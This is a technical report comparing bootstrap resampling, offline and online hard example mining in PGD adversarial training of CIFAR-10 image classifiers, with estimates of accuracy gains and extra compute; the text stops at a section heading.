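# Hard example mining and resampling in adversarial training: bootstrap, offline and online mining compared for cost and effect

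## Adversarial training, its cost, and what makes an example hard

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each image slightly to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered image instead of the original. The plain version uses every image once per epoch, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Hard example mining and resampling use some images more often than others. Bootstrap resampling picks them by chance, while mining favors images the model handles badly. Offline mining finds these with a separate scoring run, and online mining finds them from results that training already produces. Researchers disagree about whether hard examples deserve more training or less, and some want to select examples only to save computation. Much of the disagreement depends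 on how the attack works, how much computation it needs, and what each group of researchers means by "hard".

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a small fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Ordinary models have almost no resistance to such changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. A single-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

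Their remedy was to write the attacker into the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its correct label, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The perturbation $\delta$ may change no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. If the loss were low even at the true worst case for an image, no allowed change to that image could fool the model.

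Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training uses an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it looks like this:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. PGD-K repeats this step K times, usually from a random starting point inside the limit.

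Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. The usual setting is a limit of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 each. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of the same size. A pixel with value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can therefore end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Starting from 100, it reaches the limit after four steps in one direction, and the other six allow it to move back if changes elsewhere in the image have reversed its gradient.

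The evidence that ten crude PGD steps come near the worst case is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The theory also has a gap, because the weight update treats the perturbed image as fixed, and the theorem that justifies this assumes a smooth loss and an exact solution to the inner problem. Neither assumption holds for these networks. The main argument for updating the weights this way is that the training loss still falls steadily in practice.

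### Eleven passes per example

The natural unit of computation is the pass, which is one forward and one backward computation through the network for one example. Ordinary training needs one pass per example, to update the weights. Each PGD step also needs one, to compute a new gradient at the current altered image. Training with PGD-10 therefore needs eleven passes per example, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. On CIFAR-10, this raises an epoch from 50,000 passes to 550,000, and a run of 200 epochs from 10 million to 110 million.

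*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) describes adversarial training as the most reliable known defence, but reports that it still takes an order of magnitude more compute than ordinary training. An obvious way to reduce the compute is to attack with a single step, which needs only two passes per example. This often works well, but robustness can collapse without warning. In the paper's own single-step run, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within a few dozen batches, while accuracy on unaltered images kept rising and the training loss showed no sign of the collapse.

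The amount of computation an attack takes matters a great deal for hard example mining. In most of machine learning, checking whether a model gets an example right takes one forward pass, but checking it under attack first takes ten passes to construct the attack, unless training has already run them.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the figure has to be reported with the attack's name. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

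Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the model on images where this one failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, identified two reasons PGD overestimates robustness. The first is its fixed step size. The loss levels off after a few steps and running the attack for longer adds little, so a large step count is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The second is the standard cross-entropy loss. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying a model's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions or making it safer. This is a form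 of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Later evaluations gave reason to suspect gradient masking in some methods that give hard examples extra weight.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD, which adjust their own step size and use different losses, with an attack called FAB and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so is unaffected by misleading ones. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. With a version that takes slightly more compute, this was true for all but one. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. A gain measured only with PGD is therefore weak evidence of improved robustness, especially if it is only two or three points.

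### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Adversarial training is also unusual in that training for too long can make a model much less robust, which affects every comparison between methods. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely hurts, and people commonly train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that their model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the robust loss on the training images kept improving. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They named this effect robust overfitting.

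The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means setting aside some training images, measuring robust accuracy on them during training, and keeping the version of the model that scores highest. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and reached a robust accuracy of 53.1% on a smaller network, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set. They also tried penalties on large weights and two popular kinds of image augmentation. None of these beat early stopping on its own. Only extra unlabelled data clearly improved results when combined with early stopping.

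"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" reported that plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES, then a leading method with a more elaborate loss. It argued that early stopping could match nearly all the recent algorithmic gains over plain PGD training. A resampling scheme that beats a baseline trained to the last epoch may likewise have achieved nothing beyond what early stopping alone would provide.

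Robust overfitting persists in later work. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that Muon, a newer optimiser, learns faster in the early epochs but still overfits late in several runs, and it again recommends early stopping based on robust validation accuracy. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), 10.21% of test images were robust at the PGD-trained model's best checkpoint but not at the end of training. The model still classified the clean versions of these images correctly, so it had lost the safety margin around them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a method that avoids this late decline by giving the attacker a different objective from the model's. At its best checkpoint, though, this method performs about as well as the standard ones do at theirs.

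### Three measures of hardness

A hard example is a training example that the model handles badly, and there are at least three ways of making that precise.

The bluntest test of hardness is whether the model misclassifies an image under attack. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses this test for its mining schemes. The result is yes or no and holds only for the current weights and attack, so an image can be hard in one epoch and easy in the next.

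Another approach looks at the margin, meaning how close the image lies to the decision boundary, where the model's answer flips. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), whose method goes by the abbreviation GAIRAT, estimates this by counting how many PGD steps the attack needs before the model errs. An image that falls after one step is close to the boundary, and one that survives all ten gets the top score. The count costs nothing extra, since training runs the attack anyway, but it is a rough instrument. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, give the case of an image that scored 50, the maximum in that test, under ordinary PGD and 14 under a version with momentum and a better choice of step length. The same image thus looked either very safe or rather exposed, depending on the attack. They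 propose to read the margin off the model's probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x, y) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x)$$

The margin is the probability the model gives the correct class minus the probability it gives the most likely wrong class. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2. A margin of zero means the image is on the decision boundary, and a negative margin means the model misclassifies it. One can compute the margin on the clean image or the attacked one.

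The remaining measure, from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranks images by the loss on their attacked versions, averaged over all training epochs. The score $d(x)$ is the fraction of the training set whose average loss is higher than that of $x$, with ties counting half, so the hardest image scores near 0 and the easiest near 1. The paper reports that the ranking changes little with architecture or length of training, and therefore treats hardness as a property of the image itself, given the type of attack. Some of the hardest images in CIFAR-10 are ambiguous even to people, and a few are mislabeled. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a similar score that counts how often the model misclassified each image up to epoch 90.

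These measures can easily give different results. Suppose we compare two hypothetical images at the end of a 100-epoch run with PGD-10, in which the typical image has an average loss of 1.3.

- A cat that looks a little like a dog. Throughout training the attacked version has received a probability of about 0.5 for "cat", which is a loss of about 0.7. In the last epoch the attack leaves the model at 0.49 for cat and 0.47 for dog.
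- A truck half hidden behind a tree. For 80 epochs the model gave "truck" a probability of 0.05 under attack, a loss of 3.0. Then it learned the image, and for the last 20 epochs it has given 0.75, a loss of 0.29. The average over the run is 2.45.

The model classifies both images correctly under attack, so neither is hard by the misclassification test. The cat is very hard by probability margin, at 0.02, and the truck is not. The truck is among the hardest images by average loss, while the cat is easier than most. The cat's result also depends on which version of the margin is used. It survived all ten attack steps, so under GAIRAT's step count it gets the same top score as an image that no attack could cause the model to misclassify. A mining scheme would therefore favour the cat, the truck or neither, depending on its definition of hardness, which papers often cover in only a line.

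On real data the measures surely overlap. Images that a model keeps getting wrong also tend to have high losses and poor margins. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), which ranks CIFAR-10 images by another hardness score, found that accuracy under attack falls steadily as the score rises, though its models had only ordinary training and the attack had a tenth of the usual limit. But measures that correlate across 50,000 images can still disagree considerably about which few thousand are hardest, and those are the images that mining schemes pick out.

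### Where hard example mining comes from

Hard example mining predates deep learning and began in object detection, the task of finding things such as faces or cars in an image. A detector that slides a window across an image may process 100,000 background patches for every object. Nearly all of them are easy to classify, so if a model trains on a random sample, most of its training goes to easy patches such as sky and grass. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio addressed this problem in face detection. They trained a detector on all the faces and a small random set of backgrounds, added the backgrounds it mistook for faces to the training set, and trained it again. Dalal and Triggs later used the same method to detect pedestrians. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines, a version of this method reaches the same solution as training on everything. The proof relies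 on the classifier's boundary depending only on the examples nearest to it or on the wrong side of it, so the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, tell this history and explain why the practice had lapsed. The older method freezes the model while searching for errors, and repeated freezing would slow training too much for a deep network that needs hundreds of thousands of small updates. They instead searched for hard examples within each batch. Each update used two images, which together contained about 4,000 candidate regions. They computed the loss for every region, discarded near-duplicates, and trained the network only on the 128 with the highest loss. For one of their two networks, this raised mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, by 2.4 points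 over the existing rules of thumb on a standard detection benchmark.

Hard example mining was efficient and sensible in object detection for two reasons that can't be assumed to hold in adversarial training. Regions of one image share most of the forward computation, so scoring thousands of them takes little more computation than scoring a few, whereas every adversarial example needs its own attack. The large number of easy background regions that motivated the method also has no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes.

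Mining also spread to metric learning, where a network learns to place similar items close together. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) distinguish offline mining, which chooses examples before assembling a batch, from online mining, which looks for hard examples within a randomly drawn batch. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that training on only the hardest examples gives noisy gradients and poor solutions.

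The practice is still in use. In *Sequential Hard Mining*, Lafarge and Koelzer (2025) apply it to mitosis detection, the task of finding dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. They train in rounds, and after each round they raise the sampling rate of every example that the best current model misclassifies and lower it for the rest. On their validation images, the F1 score, which combines missed cells and false alarms, rose from 0.561 in the first round to 0.813 in the second and 0.818 in the third. They don't report a model trained for as many rounds with unchanged sampling, so some of the first jump may come from the extra training.

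"Bootstrap" has three meanings in this literature. Sung and Poggio's procedure was known as "bootstrapping", and *Loss Rank Mining* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) still uses that name for the version that trains support vector machines, where each round adds misclassified examples to the working set and drops the ones the model gets right. This is a form of hard example mining. In statistics, bootstrapping means drawing a sample of the original size with replacement, with every item equally likely on each draw. Hwang and colleagues use the statistical meaning. Their bootstrap scheme draws training images uniformly at random, regardless of the model's errors, and serves as the comparison for hard example mining. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) uses "bootstrap period" for the opening epochs of GAIRAT, in which every example has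 equal weight. From here on, "bootstrap" always means uniform resampling with replacement.

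## Bootstrap, offline mining and online mining: how they work and what they gained

One experiment compares bootstrap resampling, offline mining and online mining directly. Hwang and colleagues, at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, posted it in September 2020 and published it at the image-processing conference ICIP in 2021. They mainly studied weight averaging, with resampling as a side question. Every resampling result they report comes from a model trained with weight averaging, so the averaging needs to be explained first.

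### Why they average weights, and why they resample

Hwang and colleagues wanted to fix robust overfitting, which they attributed to a shortage of training data. They took this explanation from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), in which a wide network correctly classified the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack but only 47% of the test set. An old method for dealing with scarce data is to train an ensemble of several models and average their predictions, so that mistakes peculiar to one model tend to cancel out. This works better the more the models differ.

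Ensembles are poorly suited to adversarial training. Training four models takes four times the computation of training one. Hwang and colleagues also describe a "dilemma of decoupling" over which model the training attack should target. If it targets each member separately, the ensemble never trains against attacks on the ensemble as a whole, which are the ones it will face. If it targets the whole ensemble, each member trains on examples that are not the worst case for it. All the members also see the same examples, so they develop the same weaknesses.

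Weight averaging gets some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single network. Averaging an optimiser's successive positions dates back to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990, according to *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025). Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to deep networks as stochastic weight averaging in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They took a trained or partly trained network and kept training it with a learning rate that stayed high or repeatedly jumped back up. This keeps the weights moving around the edge of a region of good solutions, and the average of their positions lies closer to the middle. Stochastic weight averaging raised test accuracy by more than 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and by more than 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, with almost no extra computation.

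The link to ensembles is an approximation:

$$f_{\bar\theta}(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{\theta_i}(x), \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i$$

The left side is the prediction of one network whose weights are the average of $n$ sets of weights, and the right side is the average prediction of $n$ separate networks. The two are roughly equal if the sets of weights lie close together.

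An ensemble needs models that differ from one another. Izmailov and colleagues got some of this variety from the jumping learning rate, but when Hwang and colleagues tried this, it did worse than a constant rate. They resampled the training data instead, reasoning that because adversarial training overfits so easily, a slightly different training set in each epoch should produce a noticeably different model. The models must differ enough for their mistakes to cancel but stay close enough for the approximation to hold. The comparison of resampling schemes reports only accuracy, so it can't show directly whether resampling made the models more varied.

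### The training loop

On CIFAR-10, training starts with 100 epochs of ordinary PGD-10 adversarial training. Another 100 epochs follow, each with 391 batches, and these use the new method:

1. Attack a batch of images with ten PGD steps against the current weights.
2. Update the weights on the attacked images.
3. Add the new weights to a running average over the latest four epochs, which covers 4 × 391 = 1,564 sets of weights.
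4. After the last batch, overwrite the model's weights with the average.
5. Recompute the network's batch-normalization statistics.
6. Find the hard examples, if the scheme uses them.
7. Draw 50,000 images with replacement to serve as the next epoch's training set.

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network by their typical mean and spread, which change when the weights do. Hwang and colleagues found that recomputing these statistics on unaltered images gave similar final robustness to using adversarial examples, which would require another round of attacks in every epoch. One would expect adversarial examples to be necessary because the PGD attack relies on the same statistics. Hwang and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

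The method differs from the original mainly in overwriting the weights with their average every epoch. Izmailov and colleagues keep the average separate and use it only after training ends. Overwriting makes each epoch start from the averaged model, so the attacks in training stay close to attacks on that model, and the method avoids the dilemma of decoupling.

It also slows training down. The paper doesn't work out by how much, but the amount is easy to estimate. Suppose the updates push the weights a steady distance $d$ in each epoch, and let $v$ be the net advance per epoch after the overwriting pulls them back. The four epochs in the window started 0, $v$, $2v$ and $3v$ behind the latest starting point, or $1.5v$ on average. Within each epoch, the weights were on average $d/2$ past that epoch's start, so the new average is $d/2 - 1.5v$ past the latest starting point. This distance is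 the net advance $v$, so $v = d/5$, and four fifths of any steady movement is lost.

Hwang and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the number of epochs in the window, so the second phase starts at 0.04 instead of the baseline's 0.01. They say this follows Izmailov and colleagues, who also used a high rate. By the estimate above, the higher rate also restores most of the lost speed, bringing it to about four fifths of the baseline's.

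The pull towards the average can do harm. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that in single-step adversarial training a constant, moderate pull ruins the model because it also undoes useful progress. Its method resets the weights only when a robustness measurement shows that it is needed. Hwang and colleagues reset theirs unconditionally and got good results, perhaps because they use ten-step attacks and compensate with the learning rate.

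Anyone repeating the experiment will also find that the text describes a plain average over four epochs, but the pseudo-code switches to an exponential average once the window is full. Each new set of weights then makes up 1/1,564 of the average and the share of older weights shrinks gradually, so about 37% of the average comes from weights more than four epochs old. With the exponential average, the net advance is closer to a ninth of $d$ than a fifth, and the two versions could behave rather differently.

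### The three ways of drawing images

The bootstrap scheme, BOOT, makes a fresh set of 50,000 uniform draws for every epoch, and the computation is negligible.

Offline mining is called HEM-N, for hard example mining every N epochs, and Hwang and colleagues tried N = 1, 2 and 4. After averaging the weights, they attack the training images again and mark each one that the averaged model misclassifies. A marked image is three times as likely to be drawn as an unmarked one. Images are drawn every epoch, so under HEM-4 the same marks are used for four draws in a row. They don't specify how many steps the mining attack takes, which matters because a weaker attack would mark fewer images.

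Online mining (OHEM) marks an image when the model misclassifies its attacked version during normal training, so the marking adds almost no computation. The paper gives the factor of three only for offline mining, though it presumably applies here as well. OHEM trains on every image in the batch and uses the errors only to adjust sampling for the next epoch, unlike the method of the same name from Shrivastava and colleagues.

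The offline and online schemes also mark the errors of different models. HEM marks those of the averaged model, which starts the next epoch and is the one anyone would eventually use. OHEM marks those of a model that changes 391 times per epoch, so it evaluates the first batch with the averaged weights and the last batch with weights from 390 updates later. With the learning rate this high, some of the marks probably reflect temporary fluctuations rather than lasting weaknesses.

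Another difficulty with OHEM is that drawing with replacement leaves some images out of every epoch, so those images have no new result to mark. The paper doesn't address this. They could keep their previous marks, or count as correctly classified until they are next drawn.

### How often each image comes up

Some simple arithmetic helps in interpreting the results. None of it is in the paper, but it follows from the sampling rules.

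With $N$ equally likely images and $N$ draws, the chance that a given image never comes up is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

A bootstrap epoch therefore misses about 37% of the training set, or 18,400 of the 50,000 images, and makes up the number with repeats.

Now suppose the model misclassifies a fraction $p$ of the images, and each of these has triple weight. The weights add up to $N(1 + 2p)$. A hard image comes up $3/(1+2p)$ times per epoch on average and an easy one $1/(1+2p)$ times. Hard images fill a share $3p/(1+2p)$ of the draws, and the fraction of the training set that an epoch misses is about

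$$p\,e^{-3/(1+2p)} + (1-p)\,e^{-1/(1+2p)}$$

If the model misclassifies 40% of the images, those images make up 1.2/1.8 = 67% of the draws. A misclassified image appears 1.67 times per epoch on average, and a correctly classified one 0.56 times. Each epoch leaves out about 42% of the training set.

| Misclassified share of training set | Hard images' share of draws | Hard images missed | Easy images missed | All images missed |
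|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 8% | 43% | 40% |
| 20% | 43% | 12% | 49% | 42% |
| 40% | 67% | 19% | 57% | 42% |
| Any share, under BOOT | same as in the training set | 37% | 37% | 37% |

The 40% is only an illustration. Hwang and colleagues don't report how many training images their models misclassified, and the share should fall as training goes on. The wide network mentioned earlier eventually fitted the whole training set under attack. If that happened here, offline mining would have no images left to mark and would become the same as BOOT.

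The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much OHEM's unspecified rule matters. Suppose the same 40% of images are hard in every epoch, and an image loses its mark whenever it isn't drawn in an epoch. About a quarter of the hard images would then lack a mark at any given time, and hard images would fill about 62% of the draws instead of 67%. That gap is fairly small, so the rule probably isn't the main difference between OHEM and HEM.

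### Results

The comparison used CIFAR-10 and a pre-activation ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. All six models in the table used weight averaging, and their accuracies are measured under the PGD-10 attack.

| Scheme | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) | Change from no resampling | Change from BOOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 56.08% | – | +0.41 |
| BOOT | 55.67% | −0.41 | – |
| HEM-1 | 58.56% | +2.48 | +2.89 |
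| HEM-2 | 58.13% | +2.05 | +2.46 |
| HEM-4 | 57.49% | +1.41 | +1.82 |
| OHEM | 57.04% | +0.96 | +1.37 |

The paper prints OHEM's gain as 0.98, but its own accuracies give 0.96.

Plain adversarial training, with neither averaging nor resampling, scored 53.01%. Averaging without resampling added 3.07 points, and mining in every epoch added another 2.48, so more of the improvement came from averaging. The baseline looks fair, since Rice and colleagues got 53.3% at the best checkpoint of the same network.

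The 3.07 points come from averaging and the higher learning rate together. The learning rate is unlikely to have produced them alone. When Rice and colleagues varied the rate after the first cut, without averaging, their best robust accuracy fell from 53.3% at 0.01 to 52.2% at 0.03 and 50.7% at 0.05.

Other work supports the idea that weight averaging helps. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which appeared a month after the preprint, described averaging as unexplored in adversarial training. It found that an averaged model reached about 50% robust accuracy under PGD-40 early in training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tested averaging on a larger network. For plain PGD training, averaging raised robust accuracy from 54.15% to 57.50% under PGD-20 and from 51.35%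 to 53.98% under AutoAttack, so most of the gain remained under the stronger attack. Averaging improved AutoAttack accuracy for four of the five training methods tested, but lowered it from 50.95% to 48.94% for the fifth, MART.

But averaging weights doesn't eliminate robust overfitting, so it still matters which checkpoint a paper reports. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the averaged model also gets worse after the learning rate drops, because the earlier, better weights count for less and less in an exponential average. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) adds that the protection depends on when the averaging starts and how quickly the influence of old weights fades.

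The resampling gaps are smaller, and Hwang and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs. The 2022 comparison trained each model three times, so it gives some idea of the noise. Its standard errors under PGD-20 ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 points. If these are errors of a three-run mean, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.4 points. BOOT's loss of 0.41 is then one or two standard deviations and could easily be chance. OHEM's gain is more than two, and HEM-1's is at least about six. The 2022 comparison used a different network and attack, so this is only a rough guide, but I would be surprised if HEM-1's gain under PGD were due to chance.

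Across the three offline results, accuracy also rose with mining frequency, as expected. Hwang and colleagues call this a clear message, but the differences between neighbouring settings, 0.43 and 0.64 points, are not much larger than the noise. The 1.07-point gap between HEM-1 and HEM-4 is more convincing. Mining a quarter as often kept a little over half of the gain, which matters because each round needs extra attacks.

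OHEM did worst of the mining schemes, even though its marks are more recent than most of those HEM-4 uses, which can be several epochs old. Stale marks therefore can't fully explain OHEM's weaker result. Perhaps the averaged model's errors, even slightly out of date, are more useful to know than those of a model whose weights are still changing. But OHEM trails HEM-4 by only 0.45 points, so the gap may need no explanation.

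### Why didn't the bootstrap help?

Hwang and colleagues say that BOOT makes models worse because the harm from not seeing all the data outweighs the benefit of variety. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect in ordinary ensembles in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, where they trained ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10. When every member saw all the data and only the starting weights differed, the ensemble reached 80.72% accuracy. When the members shared their starting weights and each had its own bootstrap sample, it reached 78.40%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they trained on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the set, so the drop came mainly from the missing images rather than the repeated ones. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) also advises training every member on the full set.

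But those networks each kept the same bootstrap sample throughout training, so they never trained on a third of the images. BOOT draws a new sample every epoch. The chance that an image is missed four epochs in a row, the length of the averaging window, is about $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. After ten epochs of resampling, only two or three of the 50,000 images would not yet have been drawn, and even those were used in the first 100 epochs.

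More seriously, the amount of unseen data can't explain why BOOT lost accuracy and HEM gained it, because offline mining misses more data than BOOT and does better. When 40% of images are misclassified, offline mining misses 42% of the training set per epoch, compared with 37% for BOOT. This holds at other misclassification rates too, because for a fixed number of draws, the expected number of missed images is smallest when every image is equally likely to be drawn. The contrast is greater over four epochs, when about 11% of the easy images would never be drawn if the marks stayed the same.

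The explanation could be repaired by saying that missing images does harm only when they are hard. An epoch of BOOT misses 37% of the hard images and an epoch of HEM only 19%, at the same 40%. This is plausible and consistent with the experiment, but it is no longer an explanation about seeing the whole dataset. It comes close to saying that hard images should get more training, which is the claim in dispute.

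Another possibility is that drawing with replacement is a worse way to run gradient descent than shuffling the training set and going through it once per epoch. HaoChen and Sra (2018), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs*, proved that shuffling converges faster after enough epochs. With $n$ examples and $T$ updates, its error shrinks like $1/T^2 + n^3/T^3$, compared with $1/T$ for drawing with replacement. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which a deep network doesn't have. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that shuffling is much more common in deep learning and cites recent theory in which it does better in many settings.

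HEM and OHEM also draw with replacement, so the same penalty would apply to them. BOOT is therefore the better control for judging mining, because the only intended difference is the weight on hard images. Compared with BOOT, HEM-1 gained 2.89 points and OHEM 1.37. For choosing how to train a model, no resampling is the better baseline, because the bootstrap is optional. Over that baseline, the gains are 2.48 and 0.96 points.

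The results don't fit well with the original reason for resampling. If the benefit came from variety among the averaged models, BOOT should have shown some of it, since it changes the training set every epoch. But BOOT may have added little variety to what training already supplied. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that in ordinary ensembles, the randomness of training affected the models much more than the choice of data sample did. Mining seems to work for some other reason, and the obvious candidate is the extra training on images the model gets wrong.

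### How far the comparison reaches

The resampling comparison covers one dataset and one network. Hwang and colleagues tested the full method, with HEM-1, more widely. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 56.44% to 60.94% for a larger network on CIFAR-10, and from 25.95% to 28.61% for the small network on CIFAR-100. The small network's total gain of 2.66 points on CIFAR-100 was about half its gain on CIFAR-10. These runs changed the averaging, the learning rate and the sampling together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from mining.

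On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, plain adversarial training scored higher than the new method at the best checkpoint (67.35% against 62.98% under PGD-10) but lower on average over five neighbouring epochs (57.40% against 62.57%). The 67.35% is almost ten points above plain training's own average, so it could be an unrepresentative checkpoint or a misprint. Either way, a single best checkpoint can be an unreliable basis for comparing methods.

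All the main figures are from the best checkpoint of each run, and the paper mentions no separate validation set for choosing it. Picking the best of many checkpoints inflates every method's figures, especially when results vary widely between checkpoints. This seems to have made little difference for HEM-1, whose five-epoch average on CIFAR-10 was 58.32%, close to its best of 58.56%. The paper gives no such averages for BOOT, OHEM or the less frequent versions of HEM.

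None of the models were tested against AutoAttack. The check for gradient masking was PGD with 1,000 steps, which lowered HEM-1's accuracy only to 58.13%, but this is weaker evidence against masking than it seems.

The experiment also leaves out the most basic comparison, mining without weight averaging. Mining added 2.48 points to a model whose weights were reset to a four-epoch average after every epoch. Plain adversarial training has no such averaging to steady the model after an epoch weighted towards hard images, so mining might help less there or do harm. Hwang and colleagues also report results only for a weight of three for hard images, so we can't tell whether a smaller weight would have done as well.

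## What each scheme costs in extra attacks

Offline mining raised accuracy the most, but it requires attacking the training set a second time. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but report no timings, so the figures below are this report's own estimates, made by counting passes and assuming that mining uses the same ten-step attack as training.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary PGD-10 epoch takes eleven passes per image. HEM-1 adds ten more to attack every image with the averaged model, which increases the epoch's computation by 91%. HEM-2 runs the same attack every second epoch and HEM-4 every fourth, so they add 45% and 23% on average. OHEM and BOOT add almost no computation. On CIFAR-10, the first 100 of the 200 epochs involve no mining, so the increase over the whole run is half as large.

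| Scheme | Extra passes per image per epoch | Added cost, mining phase | Added cost, whole run | Gain over no resampling | Gain over the next cheaper mining scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOT | 0 | about 0% | about 0% | −0.41 | – |
| OHEM | about 0 | about 0% | about 0% | +0.96 | – |
| HEM-4 | 2.5 | 23% | 11% | +1.41 | +0.45 |
| HEM-2 | 5 | 45% | 23% | +2.05 | +0.64 |
| HEM-1 | 10 | 91% | 45% | +2.48 | +0.43 |

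OHEM is the obvious first choice because it gains about a point with almost no extra passes. Moving from OHEM to HEM-4 gains 0.45 points and adds 12.5 million passes over the run. Moving to HEM-2 gains another 0.64 points for another 12.5 million passes, and moving to HEM-1 gains 0.43 more for another 25 million. This last step gains the least per pass, at 0.17 points per 10 million compared with 0.51 for the step before it. But each of these differences comes from a single pair of runs, so the exact rates mean little.

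Other ways of counting compute give similar percentages. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) counts a ten-step adversarial update as nine times the compute of an ordinary one, rather than eleven. An attack step can take less compute than a training step because it needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. If this saves a third of the compute in each attack step, HEM-1 adds 87% to the compute per epoch instead of 91%.

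Measured time could differ more. *TAET* (2025), which presents a training method for datasets with very uneven class sizes, reports 54 seconds per epoch with five attack steps, 85 with ten, 208 with thirty and 270 with forty. These times fit a straight line almost perfectly, with about 6.2 seconds per step and 23 seconds for everything else. A second ten-step attack on every image would therefore add about 62 seconds, or 73%, to the 85-second epoch. The method does more than plain adversarial training, so its fixed time may be unusually large. Some fixed overhead is normal, though, so 91% is probably a little high as an estimate of added time.

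### What else could the same computation buy?

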